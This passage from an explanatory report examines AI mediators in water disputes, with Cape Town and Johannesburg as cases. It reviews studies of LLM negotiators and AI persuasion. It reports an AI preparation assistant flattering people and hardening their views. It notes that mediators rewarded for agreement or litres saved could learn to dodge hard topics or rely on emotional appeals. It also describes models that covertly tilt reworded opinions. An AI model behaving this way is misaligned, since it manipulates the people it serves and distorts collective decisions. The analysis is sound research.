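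IP = 1 − (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (√(a₁² + a₂²) × √(b₁² + b₂²))

Here a₁ and a₂ are one side's points for the two issues, and b₁ and b₂ are the other side's. In the example, IP is 1 − 3,200/6,800, or 0.53. If the farmers also put 80 points on the water, IP would be 0 and every deal would add up to 100 joint points. If each side put all its points on a different issue, IP would be 1 and both could get everything they wanted.

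In the jersey dispute, the buyer cared most about the refund, and so did the average seller. For that pair the formula gives only about 0.08, meaning they had little to trade. But sellers varied a lot, and some cared much more about the reviews.

The more there was to trade, the better AI-mediated disputes did compared with human-mediated ones. The pattern was statistically significant for the sellers' own points and narrowly missed significance for joint points (p = 0.056). The comparison excludes unmediated disputes, so it can't show whether the AI achieved more than the two sides would have on their own.

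The AI probably did better because it proposed trades far more often, at 38 percent of its opportunities to speak compared with 7 percent for the human mediators. Its messages were also more specific. For example, one suggested that the buyer return the jersey for a full refund and pay the postage, and that both sides update their reviews, while a human mediator told the parties that they would both have to compromise.

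These human mediators were beginners, as were those in earlier work by the same group. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, by Hale, Kim and colleagues, 71 of 106 observers preferred an LLM's intervention in a dispute to a novice's. An LLM playing the buyer may also have been unusually receptive to suggestions from another LLM, so the results might be weaker with people on both sides.

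### Preparing people before they meet

The mediators in the jersey dispute had a big advantage because they could see how much each issue mattered to both sides. Real mediators have to find this out, often in private conversations before the parties meet. Many don't have time for that. In a survey of over 1,000 mediators, 34 percent had no substantive conversation beforehand in civil cases, and 61 percent had none in family cases.

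*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026), which cites this survey, describes an AI system that holds these conversations. One LLM talks to the person, a second estimates the person's priorities and mood, a third checks each message before it goes out, and a fourth writes a report for a human mediator. In the experiment, 38 students prepared for an imaginary dispute with two roommates about chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty of them talked to the AI and 18 talked to a professional mediator, for 8 to 10 minutes each.

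Trust in the mediator and confidence in a good outcome rose by similar amounts in both groups. The AI estimated what students wanted more accurately than the professionals did, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95.

But the AI was too agreeable. It affirmed what students said in 36.6 percent of its messages, about twice the professionals' rate of 18.9 percent. Students also rated how important each issue was to them, from 1 to 5, before and after the conversation. Their ratings rose by an average of 0.20 after they talked to the AI and fell by 0.36 after they talked to a professional. People will find it harder to trade one issue for another when every issue has become more important to them.

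Bergen and Kraus then told the AI to challenge vague answers, ask how the roommates might see things, and test whether the student's hopes were realistic. With 22 new students, the rate of affirmation fell to 16.8 percent. Trust in the mediator no longer rose significantly, although the group was small. In this second study, Bergen and Kraus don't report whether the students became more flexible, which the new instructions were meant to achieve.

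The roommates were fictional and nobody went on to negotiate, so the experiment shows only how people felt after preparing. Bergen and Kraus intend the system to support human mediators, not replace them.

### What working mediators want from AI

Professional mediators seem to want similar help. In *MedAIting with the Mediators*, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 mediators with an average of nearly 14 years' experience. Sixteen were interested in an AI that supported a session without taking it over, for example by listing the issues and the interests behind each one. Ten wanted live notes or suggested questions. Others wanted help with scheduling, consent forms or a first draft of the agenda.

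Fewer mediators would want an AI that kept proposing deals, as the one in the jersey dispute did. Many avoid suggesting solutions and prefer to ask why people want what they want, although those who handle business disputes and small claims are often more direct. One mediator told a textbook story in which two people argue over an orange until they discover that one wants the pulp and the other the rind. Several also judged success by whether the parties could talk to each other afterwards, even if they had signed nothing. Neighbours who share a river need this more than strangers who argue over a jersey, because they will have to negotiate again in the next drought.

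The interviews also suggest that an AI would struggle with people who take part in bad faith, and that it may miss a tense posture or a long silence, from which an experienced mediator can tell that somebody is unhappy with a proposal. Garcia Ayala and colleagues add that an AI would have to put the values of the mediator, the parties, the institution or the paying client first, and that any choice would conflict with someone else's values. The human mediator would also have to check the AI's work and defend it to the parties, which could use up much of the time saved.

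All 21 mediators said mediation depends on the parties being willing to take part. Software can invite a city or a farmers' association to negotiate, but it can't give them a reason to want a deal.

### A mediator among simulated negotiators

Experiments with more parties are expensive to run with people, so researchers often simulate them. Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *ProMediate*, tested AI mediators in six scenarios from Harvard Law School's negotiation courses, with LLMs playing all the parties. In one scenario, four states, an environment ministry and a basin authority share a river in its third year of extreme drought. They have to agree on who predicts and audits water use, what happens to unused allocations, and who leaves water in the river for the environment. The options for unused water include giving it to the environment, letting it flow to the states downstream,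 and letting the state that has it auction or store it.

One mediator had only simple instructions about when and how to speak. The other, which Liu and colleagues call socially intelligent, first looked for misunderstandings, strong emotions, poor reasoning and communication failures. It then drafted three possible responses and chose the most promising. Another LLM scored how much the parties agreed throughout each conversation. The table shows how much this score rose between the first ten turns and the last ten.

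| How the parties behaved | No mediator | Simple mediator | Socially intelligent mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7% | 20.1% | 22.6% |
| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.5% | 14.3% | 13.3% |
| No particular style | 11.4% | 10.9% | 11.4% |
| Competing | 6.8% | 7.0% | 10.7% |

The socially intelligent mediator helped most when the parties competed, which is probably the closest match to a drought. But when the parties settled the easy topics first and put off the hardest ones, both mediators did worse than no mediator. Liu and colleagues think frequent interruptions can disrupt an agreement that is already forming, so a mediator needs to recognize when not to intervene.

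Good interventions are also hard to identify by their immediate effects. An LLM judge's ratings of the interventions barely correlated with changes in agreement over the next few turns. Sometimes the parties rejected a sensible suggestion. At other times the mediator brought a hidden disagreement into the open, which lowered the agreement score but may have been necessary. If a city rewarded its mediator for raising agreement scores, the mediator could learn to avoid difficult subjects.

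Each figure in the table averages 30 conversations, five from each scenario, so the results say little about the river talks in particular.

### Six firms on one river

In *Framing the commons*, Ghadjari, Saidi and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents roles and let them work out what they wanted, whereas the parties in *ProMediate* began with fixed preferences. The agents represented six firms that draw on the same river, which runs low in the dry season. In each of eight discussions, they chose either a flexible or a restricted water policy for the next 15 years. The flexible policy let each firm adapt and trade water with few limits, and the restricted policy set tighter shared limits in the dry season.

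| What the agents were told | Discussions | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|
| They are company experts, in finance or irrigation for example | 3 | Flexible |
| The same, with warnings about drought, crop losses and rising costs | 2 | Flexible |
| The same, with a warning about the tragedy of the commons | 1 | Flexible |
| They are landowners who care about the land's long-term future | 1 | Restricted |
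| They are landowners who want quick returns and the option to sell | 1 | Flexible |

The agents treated the evidence of scarcity as a business problem that firms could handle by trading water, storing it or changing crops. When the moderator raised the tragedy of the commons, several replied that a market price would discourage overuse. Only the role of long-term landowner changed the decision.

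That result rests on one discussion, and the agents' role nearly dictated their choice. The flexible policy isn't obviously wrong, since trade can move water to where people need it most. The more worrying finding is that whoever wrote the roles largely decided the outcome, while the facts about the river made no difference. If a city used agents like these to predict how businesses would react to a new limit, an official who described the businesses as profit-seeking firms could get the opposite answer from one who described them as long-standing members of the community, and neither answer would come from the businesses themselves.

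### How far simulated people resemble real ones

At least seven of these eight discussions ended unanimously, although the firms were of different sizes and the policies would have affected them differently. In *Who Speaks for the Water?*, Lillo-Saavedra, Salgado-Vargas and colleagues (2026) also found unanimity in a much larger simulation of a dispute over a planned reservoir in Chile's Longaví valley. They based their agents on a survey of 293 water users, nine interviews and 456 press articles and official documents. Of the 75 agents who played small farmers, 30 began in favour of the reservoir, 30 against it and 15 neutral. Within 7 to 14 simulated months, all of them opposed it.

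Farmers, companies and officials in a real valley would be very unlikely to agree so completely. The design may have made the agents agree more, because a single LLM wrote all their arguments and each agent read the same summary of the debate before the next round. The AI representatives on the HABERMOLT website also sounded too much alike. Such similarity is a serious flaw in a test of mediation, because mediators have to deal with disagreement.

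The simulation also produced a finding that reflects one of its own assumptions. Lillo-Saavedra and colleagues conclude that state institutions had little influence over the debate despite their formal authority. But they had designed the agent for the state water agency to collect others' arguments without being able to persuade anyone, so the simulation can't show whether the real agency has any influence.

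Simulated groups sometimes respond to a change as real groups do. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), LLM agents played a game in which five players share the upkeep of a settlement. The group survived in 81 percent of games when the players could talk and 71 percent when they couldn't. Talking also helped people in Ostrom's laboratory games.

A direct comparison was less encouraging. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025), people and LLM agents played the same game of harvesting apples from six trees. The apples grow back, but a tree dies when somebody takes its last one. People usually left the last apples alone, while the agents tended to take them. Talking helped the agents a lot, but they still did worse than the people. It made only a modest difference to the people, who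 were doing well without it. An estimate based on the agents would therefore have greatly overstated how much talking helped these people.

The choice of simulation method can matter as much as the choice of model. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2025) used four methods to simulate irrigation and fishing on the Amu Darya, a river in Central Asia. The methods produced strikingly different patterns of behaviour for the same river and farmers. A city that used only one method wouldn't know how much the method had affected the result.

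Simulations are still useful for testing the mediator itself. A city could run its software through thousands of simulated negotiations to find out whether it interrupts too often, leaks confidential information or favours the party that writes the most, and fix any faults before they do harm. A mediator that passes would still need to be tested with real people, who might be angry, tired or worried about losing a farm. Many of these experiments used models well behind those of late 2026. Newer models may imitate people better, but the city would have to check that against real behaviour too.

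### What water diplomats hope for and fear

People who have worked on real water disputes are more concerned about who controls the information. Kim and Ahmad (2025) interviewed 16 experts in water diplomacy in late 2023 for *Making water knowledge with Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were practitioners, including former negotiators and mediators, and five were scholars.

Many of the experts hoped that AI would fill gaps in the data. Countries often keep their river data secret or share it too slowly to be useful. Vietnam, for example, gets too little data from China about the Red River, so it uses machine learning to predict water levels in Chinese reservoirs upstream. Forecasts like these can warn people of floods and give negotiators a clearer idea of how much water they will have to share. Some also hoped for better translation, because countries sometimes negotiate in English when neither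 side speaks it well.

But not every country can build such tools or check the results. One expert described weaker countries that distrusted shared data because a stronger neighbour stored it. Another said a country had refused to join a data system because it feared that a more capable neighbour would manipulate it. In Swedish Defence University's *AI reshapes international water diplomacy*, Kim warns that a country could present its own AI forecasts as neutral during talks, even though the other countries couldn't access or understand the model. A leader could also blame the AI for a decision that left people without water.

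Better data might make cooperation less likely. Kim (2025), in *Shall We Ask ChatGPT About Water During Negotiation?*, points out that a country that can measure its neighbour's water by satellite has less reason to negotiate for the figures. Similarly, if South Africa's national water department could see from satellite images how full the farmers' private dams were, it might be less likely to ask the farmers, who might then feel watched instead of consulted.

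One practitioner thought the hardest disputes were about trust and seldom about information, and said, "I don't see how AI strengthened this trust." This fits Cape Town, given the rivalry between the city and the national government. An AI forecast could also contain a mistake like the one in the city's Day Zero projections, and be harder to question. It would help if the city, the department and the farmers could all run the same model and change its assumptions to see which of their disagreements were about facts.

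The interviews record expert opinions from 2023, mostly about forecasting and data. All but four of the experts were based in the Global North. Kim and Ahmad found no case in which countries had opened new negotiations because of an AI tool's output.

### From two parties to four million

The jersey dispute had two parties, and each could carry out its side of a deal straight away, the seller by sending the refund and the buyer by deleting the review. Nobody can carry out a water agreement on behalf of a whole city. Even if every residents' association in Cape Town had agreed to a limit of 50 litres a day, each household would still have decided how long to run the shower.

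The number of possible trades also grows quickly with the number of parties. Two parties form one pair, six form 15 and a hundred form 4,950. An LLM could keep track of them all, but people would still have to understand and accept the result. A trade that suits two groups can also leave a third worse off, and in a city the third group may not be taking part in the talks.

The results should carry over best to disputes between one household and the city over a bill, a leak or a device that restricts the flow of water. These are often angry disputes between two parties, and an official can sign for the city. The two sides often have something to trade as well, because the city may care most about stopping the waste and the household about clearing its debt. But if the city ran the AI mediator, one party to the dispute would control the mediation, and critics have already said that families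 accepted water management devices under pressure. An independent body would therefore have to run the mediator.

It is also reasonable to expect some benefit in talks between organisations that can keep their promises, such as the city, the national department and the fruit growers' association. The *ProMediate* results suggest that a good mediator might help a little when such parties compete, but no one has shown this in talks between real organisations over an actual water supply.

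When a decision affects every household, an AI mediator could help representatives negotiate, but it couldn't ensure that they represent everyone affected. Ratepayers' associations can't speak for people who share a tap, and residents may not feel that they have agreed to a deal their council adopts.

An AI mediator could help here by talking privately with thousands of residents and telling their representatives what they would accept or refuse. Bergen and Kraus designed their system to talk to every party at the same time, so the number of residents wouldn't be an obstacle. But if the system agreed too readily with everyone, as their first version did, it could harden the views of thousands of households within a week, leaving their representatives less room to compromise than if the residents had never been consulted.

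## How an AI mediator could steer a group or be gamed by it

A mediator that agrees with everyone can harden people's positions without anyone wanting it to. A mediator can also push a group towards a particular result, in one of four ways:

- The authority that runs the mediator gives it an aim that the participants don't share.
- The company that supplies the model builds in a leaning.
- Participants misstate their views to shift the result.
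- The model tilts the outcome although nobody intended it to.

An unintended tilt is probably the hardest of these to notice, because nobody has a motive that might give it away.

### A tilt that nobody intended

A mediator that drafts statements has to reword what people wrote, and rewording can change the meaning. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine LLMs from five model families short texts people had written on 13 contested topics. They asked the models to turn the texts into better social media posts while keeping each writer's voice and meaning. They scored the opinion in each version from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

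Every model tilted the texts. For example, a small Google model made posts on feminism and abortion more favourable and posts on atheism less favourable. Asking a model for its opinion wouldn't reliably reveal its tilt, because models' stated opinions correlated only moderately with their tilts (0.41), and on atheism the two were opposed. The study didn't cover water, so it can't show how a model would tilt texts about water tariffs or limits.

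Rewording also changes how the writer comes across. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 1,501 people in the UK write paragraphs on political questions, then edit an AI version until it reflected their view. Other people read both without knowing which was which. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI versions made writers seem 7.8 points more confident, 4.5 points more extreme and 3.7 points less angry. They also more than quadrupled the odds that a writer seemed to have a higher income. A council deciding who can afford a tariff could therefore mistake a struggling family's reworded complaint for one from a calm, well-off graduate.

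### How a small tilt can grow

Tsirtsis and colleagues used a standard model of opinion change to work out what happens when people keep reading each other's AI-edited posts. At each step, everyone updates their opinion:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion that others seem to hold

Here λ is stubbornness, the weight people give to their original view. The AI changes what others seem to think:

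apparent opinion = m × actual opinion + (1 − m) × ν

The AI pulls every opinion towards ν, and the pull is stronger when m is smaller.

Suppose residents' support for a strict water limit averages 0.5, with λ = 0.2, m = 0.9 and ν = 0.9. The AI makes an opinion of 0.5 look like 0.54, a tilt of only 0.04. After one round average support is 0.532, after two it is 0.555, and it eventually settles at 0.614. If everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others, the final shift is the original tilt multiplied by

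(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

which is about 2.9 in this example.

The researchers also ran a simulation on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, using the tilt they had measured on abortion. With 60 percent of users letting the AI edit their posts, average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the original tilt. This is an extreme case, because in the simple formula a multiple that high requires people to give their original view at most about a tenth of the weight. The opinions were simulated, so the result shows only how a tilt could spread.

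People who use the Habermas Machine see only a few statements and never read each other's posts, so there is less room for this kind of growth. But merging thousands of opinions in rounds could have a similar effect, because the same model rewrites the text in every round. Combining Cape Town's 61,002 comments on the drought charge would take five rounds. If each round tilted the text as much as in the example, an average view of 0.5 would become 0.66.

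### AI agents inside the group

The tilt can also come from AI systems that take part as members. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), groups of 24 members, some of them LLM agents, had to find a common way to describe an abstract shape. In each of 40 rounds, the members worked in random pairs. Both partners described the shape, then saw each other's description and a score for how similar the two descriptions were.

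With three agents, a group's final descriptions were 8 percent more alike than those of all-human groups. With eight agents they were 23 percent less alike, and with twelve about 15 percent less. With 18 agents they were slightly more alike than those of all-human groups, but the people in these groups were mostly adopting the agents' way of describing the shape.

Larger groups also used more geometric descriptions. Groups with three agents settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while groups with 18 settled on "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". The average score fell from 0.80 with three agents to 0.05 with 18, on a scale from 0 (a purely geometric description) to 1 (a vivid comparison with something real).

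The descriptions also became slightly less informative, falling from 5.42 to 5.32 ideas per ten words. People in the groups with 18 agents agreed less with the final description, even though they had adopted it.

The agents steered the group without being told to. They started out with similar wording and changed it less than people did, so the group drifted towards it. Agreeing on wording for a shape creates no winners or losers, and people with water at stake might resist more. But the AI representatives on HABERMOLT also sounded alike. If most households in a drought sent one, a group might settle on "reduce discretionary consumption" where neighbours talking to each other would have said "no hosepipes".

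### What a supplier can build in

A supplier can bias an AI model with a single sentence in its instructions. The social network X uses the AI model Grok to explain posts, and publishes the instructions it gives the model for this. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran these instructions on 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. Grok's explanations backed the writer's side 35 percent of the time for posts supporting abortion rights, and more than half the time for posts opposing them. The researchers traced the difference to a guideline telling the model to challenge "mainstream narratives". When they removed it, they no longer found a significant bias.

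Readers may not notice such a leaning. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on questions such as the death penalty. Some of them got suggestions from an AI that the researchers had set to favour one side. Their views ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's side on a five-point scale, and even people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted. About three-quarters of those who got suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) had reported a similar effect with the much older GPT-3.

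Most AI suppliers would have no stake in a city's water tariff, but one that ran water-cooled data centres there would, and one that hoped to win more contracts from the city might.

### A city in a hurry

The city has the most obvious motive to steer the discussion. Suppose it needs to cut water use by next month, and its forecasters put the chance of reaching Day Zero by May at one in five. It could tell its mediator to open every discussion with "the taps could run dry in May" and leave out the odds. Although the warning is true and the cause is good, a family of nine might accept a limit it would have fought had it known the odds. The city would then present the result as the residents' own agreement.

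A current AI system would be good at steering a group. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change paid volunteers' views on British policy issues. On a 100-point scale, the AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

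The same speed makes errors hard to catch. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and the volunteers mostly couldn't tell them apart. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported an earlier set of experiments with 76,977 people, in which the most persuasive set-ups made inaccurate claims 29.7 percent of the time, compared with 16.0 percent on average. But when the researchers told a model to make things up, it became less accurate without becoming more persuasive. The errors therefore seem to be a by-product of packing in so many claims, and a city wouldn't have to lie to be persuasive.

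An AI mediator would also have to change what people do, which is a different task from changing what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that a conversation with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in a second. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The table shows results for some of the strategies tested in the second experiment.

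| What the AI was told to do | Increase in petition signing, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Give information about the issue | 16.2 |
| Lead people from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 |
| Help people plan when and how to act | 21.2 |
| Combine all the strategies, including appeals to emotion and regret | 23.7 |

Information changed opinions well but was the weakest way to get people to act. If a city rewarded a system only for litres saved, the system might learn to rely less on information and more on appeals to emotion and regret. But helping people plan achieved most of the extra effect on action, and a city could do that openly, for example by helping a household decide who will collect the shower water.

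Saving water takes daily effort, unlike signing a petition, which takes a minute. The effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments, about two-fifths of the change in opinion remained after a month. In the later experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. A city might accept short-lived effects if it cared only about the next month, but it would need residents to believe its warnings again in the next drought.

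Knowing more about each household might not make the mediator much more persuasive. In a simulation described in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) found that tailoring messages increased an AI's influence when it took sides, but LLMs played all the people. In the 2025 experiments with real people, tailoring added less than half a point on average. The larger risk is the aim the city sets for the mediator. The city should keep any water-saving target out of the mediator's instructions and run its persuasion campaign separately, under its own name.

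### Overstating an objection

Participants can steer the mediator too. In the earlier example about covering the drought deficit, the guest house owner mildly disliked charging by use. If scores were averaged, the owner could defeat that option by writing angrily enough to seem strongly opposed. This wouldn't work with rankings, because the owner had already ranked the option last.

But people can still lie about the order in which they rank the options. Suppose nine residents vote on three ways of limiting water use: a limit for each person, the same limit for every household, or the same percentage cut for everyone.

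| Residents | Honest ranking |
|---|---|
| Four | Per household, per person, equal cut |
| Three | Per person, per household, equal cut |
| Two | Equal cut, per person, per household |

If everyone is honest, the limit per person wins, beating the limit per household by 5 to 4 and the equal cut by 7 to 2. Now suppose the first four, who want the limit per household, pretend to like the limit per person least. The equal cut then beats the limit per person by 6 to 3, while the limit per household beats the equal cut by 7 to 2. Under the Schulze method, this gives the limit per household an indirect win over the limit per person with a strength of 6. That outweighs its direct loss by 5 votes to 4, so the limit per household wins.

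They would need to know roughly how the others would vote, and all four would have to take part, because with only three the two limits would tie. Four strangers who never talk would find this hard, but a ratepayers' association could organise it quickly. A better voting rule can't remove the problem entirely. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that under every non-random ranked voting rule with at least three possible winners, a voter can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly, unless one voter decides everything.

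Rankings also don't prevent people from giving false information. A couple who claim to have six people at home can get more water under a per-person limit, however they vote. And because the mediator drafts the options from people's comments, a group that coordinates its comments can influence which options everyone else ranks.

### Comments that nobody wrote

Inventing participants is easier than coordinating real ones. In 2023 the UK government consulted the public on smoking and youth vaping and received 118,756 responses. According to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), the health department identified 90,835 of them as bot responses. Nearly all the bot responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, while four out of five genuine respondents supported the restrictions. If the department had counted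 every response, support would have appeared to be under 20%.

Bowthorpe (2026) reports in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’* that the department excluded the suspect responses. Despite the headline, the case doesn't show that AI wrote anything. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) notes that the flagged responses contained only multiple-choice answers, and that the researchers couldn't check the department's classification or identify the sender. Almost all the flagged responses answered the same three questions, which must have made them easier to spot. An LLM could have made them harder to spot by giving each one a different age, suburb and grievance.

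A case in California comes closer to that. In June 2025 the air quality agency for the Los Angeles area voted on rules to phase down gas heaters. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by GovTech, found that more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules came through CiviClick, a company that sells an AI-powered advocacy platform. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5, according to SEJ's *Did Fake Comments Sink SoCal Clean Heat Rules?*. When the agency's staff contacted a sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written the comments, as campaigners for an inquiry pointed out in CleanTechnica's *Advocates call on California Attorney General* (2026).

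Three denials can't establish how many of the 20,000 emails were fake, and people who use a platform to send their own opinions have done nothing wrong. Planning Magazine writes more cautiously that AI "may have helped generate" the emails. It is also unclear whether the emails changed any votes, although one changed vote would have tied the board.

Honest use of AI can also overwhelm an office. Kommersant (2026), summarising a report in the Guardian, quotes a caseworker at Britain's Labour Party as saying that half the emails the party receives are now made with AI in some way. Researchers call swamping public bodies with AI-written requests "agentic flooding". An LLM can help officials read all these messages, but a mediator that gave every comment equal weight would make a large number of fake comments look like majority opinion.

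### Defences and their weak points

A city could start by publishing the mediator's instructions. Residents could then see whether it had a target for saving water, and researchers could test each line, as they did with X's instructions. But instructions don't reveal a model's own bias. The models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested changed people's opinions despite instructions to preserve them, and Röttger and colleagues found that adding a 113-word instruction to keep the writer's stance made no significant difference.

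Running several companies' models on the same comments would help expose a leaning that only one company had built in. It would be less useful against a leaning they all share. Röttger and colleagues tested models from three rival companies and never found two of them significantly distorting the same trait in opposite directions, so agreement among the models may just reflect a shared flaw.

The mediator could show participants how it has interpreted their views so that they can correct it, though most people probably wouldn't. In Röttger and colleagues' main study, people edited only 23 percent of the AI's paragraphs, and they preferred the AI's paragraph to their own 63 percent of the time. Warning them that AI can distort their views didn't change either behavior. A specific question, such as "do you want the limit to apply per person or per household?", would probably catch more mistakes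 than asking people to approve a polished paragraph. People could also write down their own view before the AI suggests anything, as Mor Naaman, one of the autocomplete researchers, does.

Outside auditors could check for a tilt by inventing a group in which three people want a limit per person and two want one per household, then swapping the sides and checking that the mediator's statement swaps too. This would take days rather than months, but it would cover only the version they tested, and the supplier could update the model the next day. The city would have to freeze the version and keep records for the auditors. It couldn't count on the law to require any of this. Tsirtsis and colleagues think even the European Union's rules would probably not prevent such tilts, and the EU's strictest duties for online platforms, including independent audits, apply only to platforms with at least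 45 million monthly users.

Verified identity would have stopped most of the vaping bots and made it harder to use other people's names. It wouldn't stop real people from exaggerating or from submitting text written by the same campaign. It could also keep out the people Cape Town heard from least. If the city checked identity through water accounts, it would exclude households in informal settlements and backyard shacks, and owners of unlicensed boreholes would be even less likely to say what they use. An independent body could check identities, pass on the comments without names, and place staff at shared taps to register people who have no account.

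Finally, anyone who disagrees with the group's statement could have the right to add an objection in their own words, which the AI may not edit. This would preserve the anger and detail that rewording removes, and give councillors something to check the statement against. But an objection doesn't oblige the council to change anything, and if 10,000 people added one, officials would need an LLM to summarise them. People who don't realise that a mediator has steered them also have no reason to object. The city could therefore privately ask every participant, a week after the vote, whether they still agree with the statement, and publish the result. In the groups with 18 AI agents, the final descriptions looked like strong agreement, and researchers learned only by asking that people were less happy with them.

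## Who may decide: trust in the restrictions of late 2026

Even a mediator that steers nobody would depend on people believing what their city tells them about its water. Cape Town, Johannesburg and Tshwane have restricted water use this summer, according to allAfrica's *South African Cities Head to Summer of Water Restrictions* (2026), as an El Niño strengthens towards a record. This warming of the tropical Pacific often brings hot, dry summers to southern Africa. But the three cities have different problems, so their residents have different reasons to doubt what they are told.

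### Cape Town restricts early

Cape Town's Level 1 rules ask everyone to use at least 10 percent less water, and InAfrika's *Cape Town Level 1 water restrictions* (2026) reports that people may water gardens only on Tuesdays and Saturdays. In November, SAnews' *Cape Town residents urged to use water sparingly* (2026) reported the city's concern that residents were using 912 million litres a day, against a target of 860 million, and that the dams were 71.7 percent full. The dams had been about as full in November 2015, a little over two years before the 50-litre limit. Critics accused the city of acting too late in that drought, which makes an early and mild limit easier to defend now. The city also didn't decide alone. The national department assesses the whole dam system each year, and Bizcommunity's *Western Cape’s low dam levels trigger water restrictions* reports that the national water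 minister confirmed the restrictions.

Some residents still suspect that the city wants their money, and Schutters thinks they have some grounds, because the tariff schedule looks partly like a way to stabilise the city's finances. At the 2026 rates, a household that cuts its monthly use from 20 kl to 18 pays R100, or 13 percent, less. Asking people to use less water is therefore a poor way to raise money, but as in 2017, the lost income gives the city a reason to charge more afterwards, especially now that the High Court has struck down its fixed charge. The dams can be low while the city also needs the revenue. The city could answer much of the suspicion by publishing how much it expects the tariff to bring in and what it will spend the money on.

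Residents could also ask why they must save 10 percent when a 6 percent cut would meet the target. The city probably set the higher figure because it expects many people not to comply, but to answer the question it would have to admit that.

A better-founded complaint is that the city has been slow to find new water. Kretzmann (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that the city's post-Day Zero programme to add 300 million litres a day will not be fully running until 2036. The desalination plant is five years late because the state port company wants the site. The national department's scheme to pump river water into the Voëlvlei Dam, once due in 2023, is now expected in 2030. Kretzmann also calculates that water use has risen about 50 percent in nine years, while the population grew about 22 percent. That comparison starts in September 2017, when residents were already under severe restrictions,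 so part of the rise is people returning to normal use.

### Johannesburg has full dams and dry taps

In early November, some households in Johannesburg had been without water for more than ten days, although the dams that supply the region were full. In *Johannesburg water crisis* (King, 2026), Mike Muller, a former head of the national water department, says the city's neglected pipes lose more than 30 percent of the water supplied. Mayor Dada Morero put more emphasis on demand, saying people were using water faster than the reservoirs could refill. He also blamed labour action for delays.

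The officials have figures to support the restrictions. Rand Water, which sells treated water in bulk to cities in the region, says that several municipalities keep exceeding their limits despite repeated appeals (Coetzer, 2026, *Tshwane reinstates water restrictions as residents face fines*). The provincial government then called on municipalities to assess their supplies and adopt Level 2 restrictions (Bega, 2026, *Joburg tightens water restrictions as consumers face higher tariffs*). Johannesburg did so on 21 November, banning all garden watering with drinking water and asking for a saving of 200 million litres a day.

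Thorne (2026), in *South Africa*, gives Rand Water's figures for September. The table combines them with Muller's estimate of leakage.

| Johannesburg's water | MLD |
|---|---|
| Entering the city's pipes in September | 1,724 |
| The city's allocation | 1,356 |
| Lost to leaks, at 30 percent | 517 |
| Left for people to use | 1,207 |
| Saving that the restrictions aim for | 200 |

Rand Water measures the water that flows into the pipes, so its figure for "use" includes leaks. If Muller's estimate is right, the amount people use is already below the allocation. Stopping about 70% of the leakage would bring the city within its allocation without anyone using less water. Even if the restrictions worked perfectly, they alone would leave the city 168 MLD over.

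The best argument for the restrictions is that no city could repair that many leaks in a summer. The water expert Richard Holden told Thorne that they were necessary and could bring "temporary respite", though they would not replace any pipes. He expects residents to ignore the restrictions until they receive their bills.

The leaks became this bad over many years. According to the Auditor-General, the city spent 0.3 percent of the value of its assets on repairs and maintenance, while the National Treasury's minimum is 8 percent. In 2024/25 the city lost R2 billion worth of water to leaks, more than the R1.2 billion capital budget of its utility, Johannesburg Water. Jack Sekwaila, a former member of the mayoral committee, said the city moved the utility's income into a central account every day and gave too little back. Since August the utility has been allowed to keep 70 percent of its income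 for repairs and new works. More money may come from outside. In *Brace for the super El Niño summer of proactive water restrictions*, Stoddard (2026) reports that R10 billion is available, but blames the crisis on state failure as well as the weather.

Ferrial Adam, director of the campaign group WaterCAN, said that cities can't ask residents to change their behaviour without showing that they are changing their own. Johannesburg has started to do this. In *City implements Level 2 water restrictions to stabilise supply* (2026), the city tells municipal departments to stop watering parks with drinking water and road builders to use treated wastewater. It also promises more leak repairs, but gives no number or date that residents could check.

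### Who loses water first

Johannesburg Water also plans to reduce supply to areas with prepaid meters and to areas where it bills households for an assumed amount of water, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). The Water Crisis Committee, a civic group, said it was unjust to cut supply to the areas billed on assumed use because many households there already use only the minimum. It wants the cuts to start in affluent suburbs where people use the most water.

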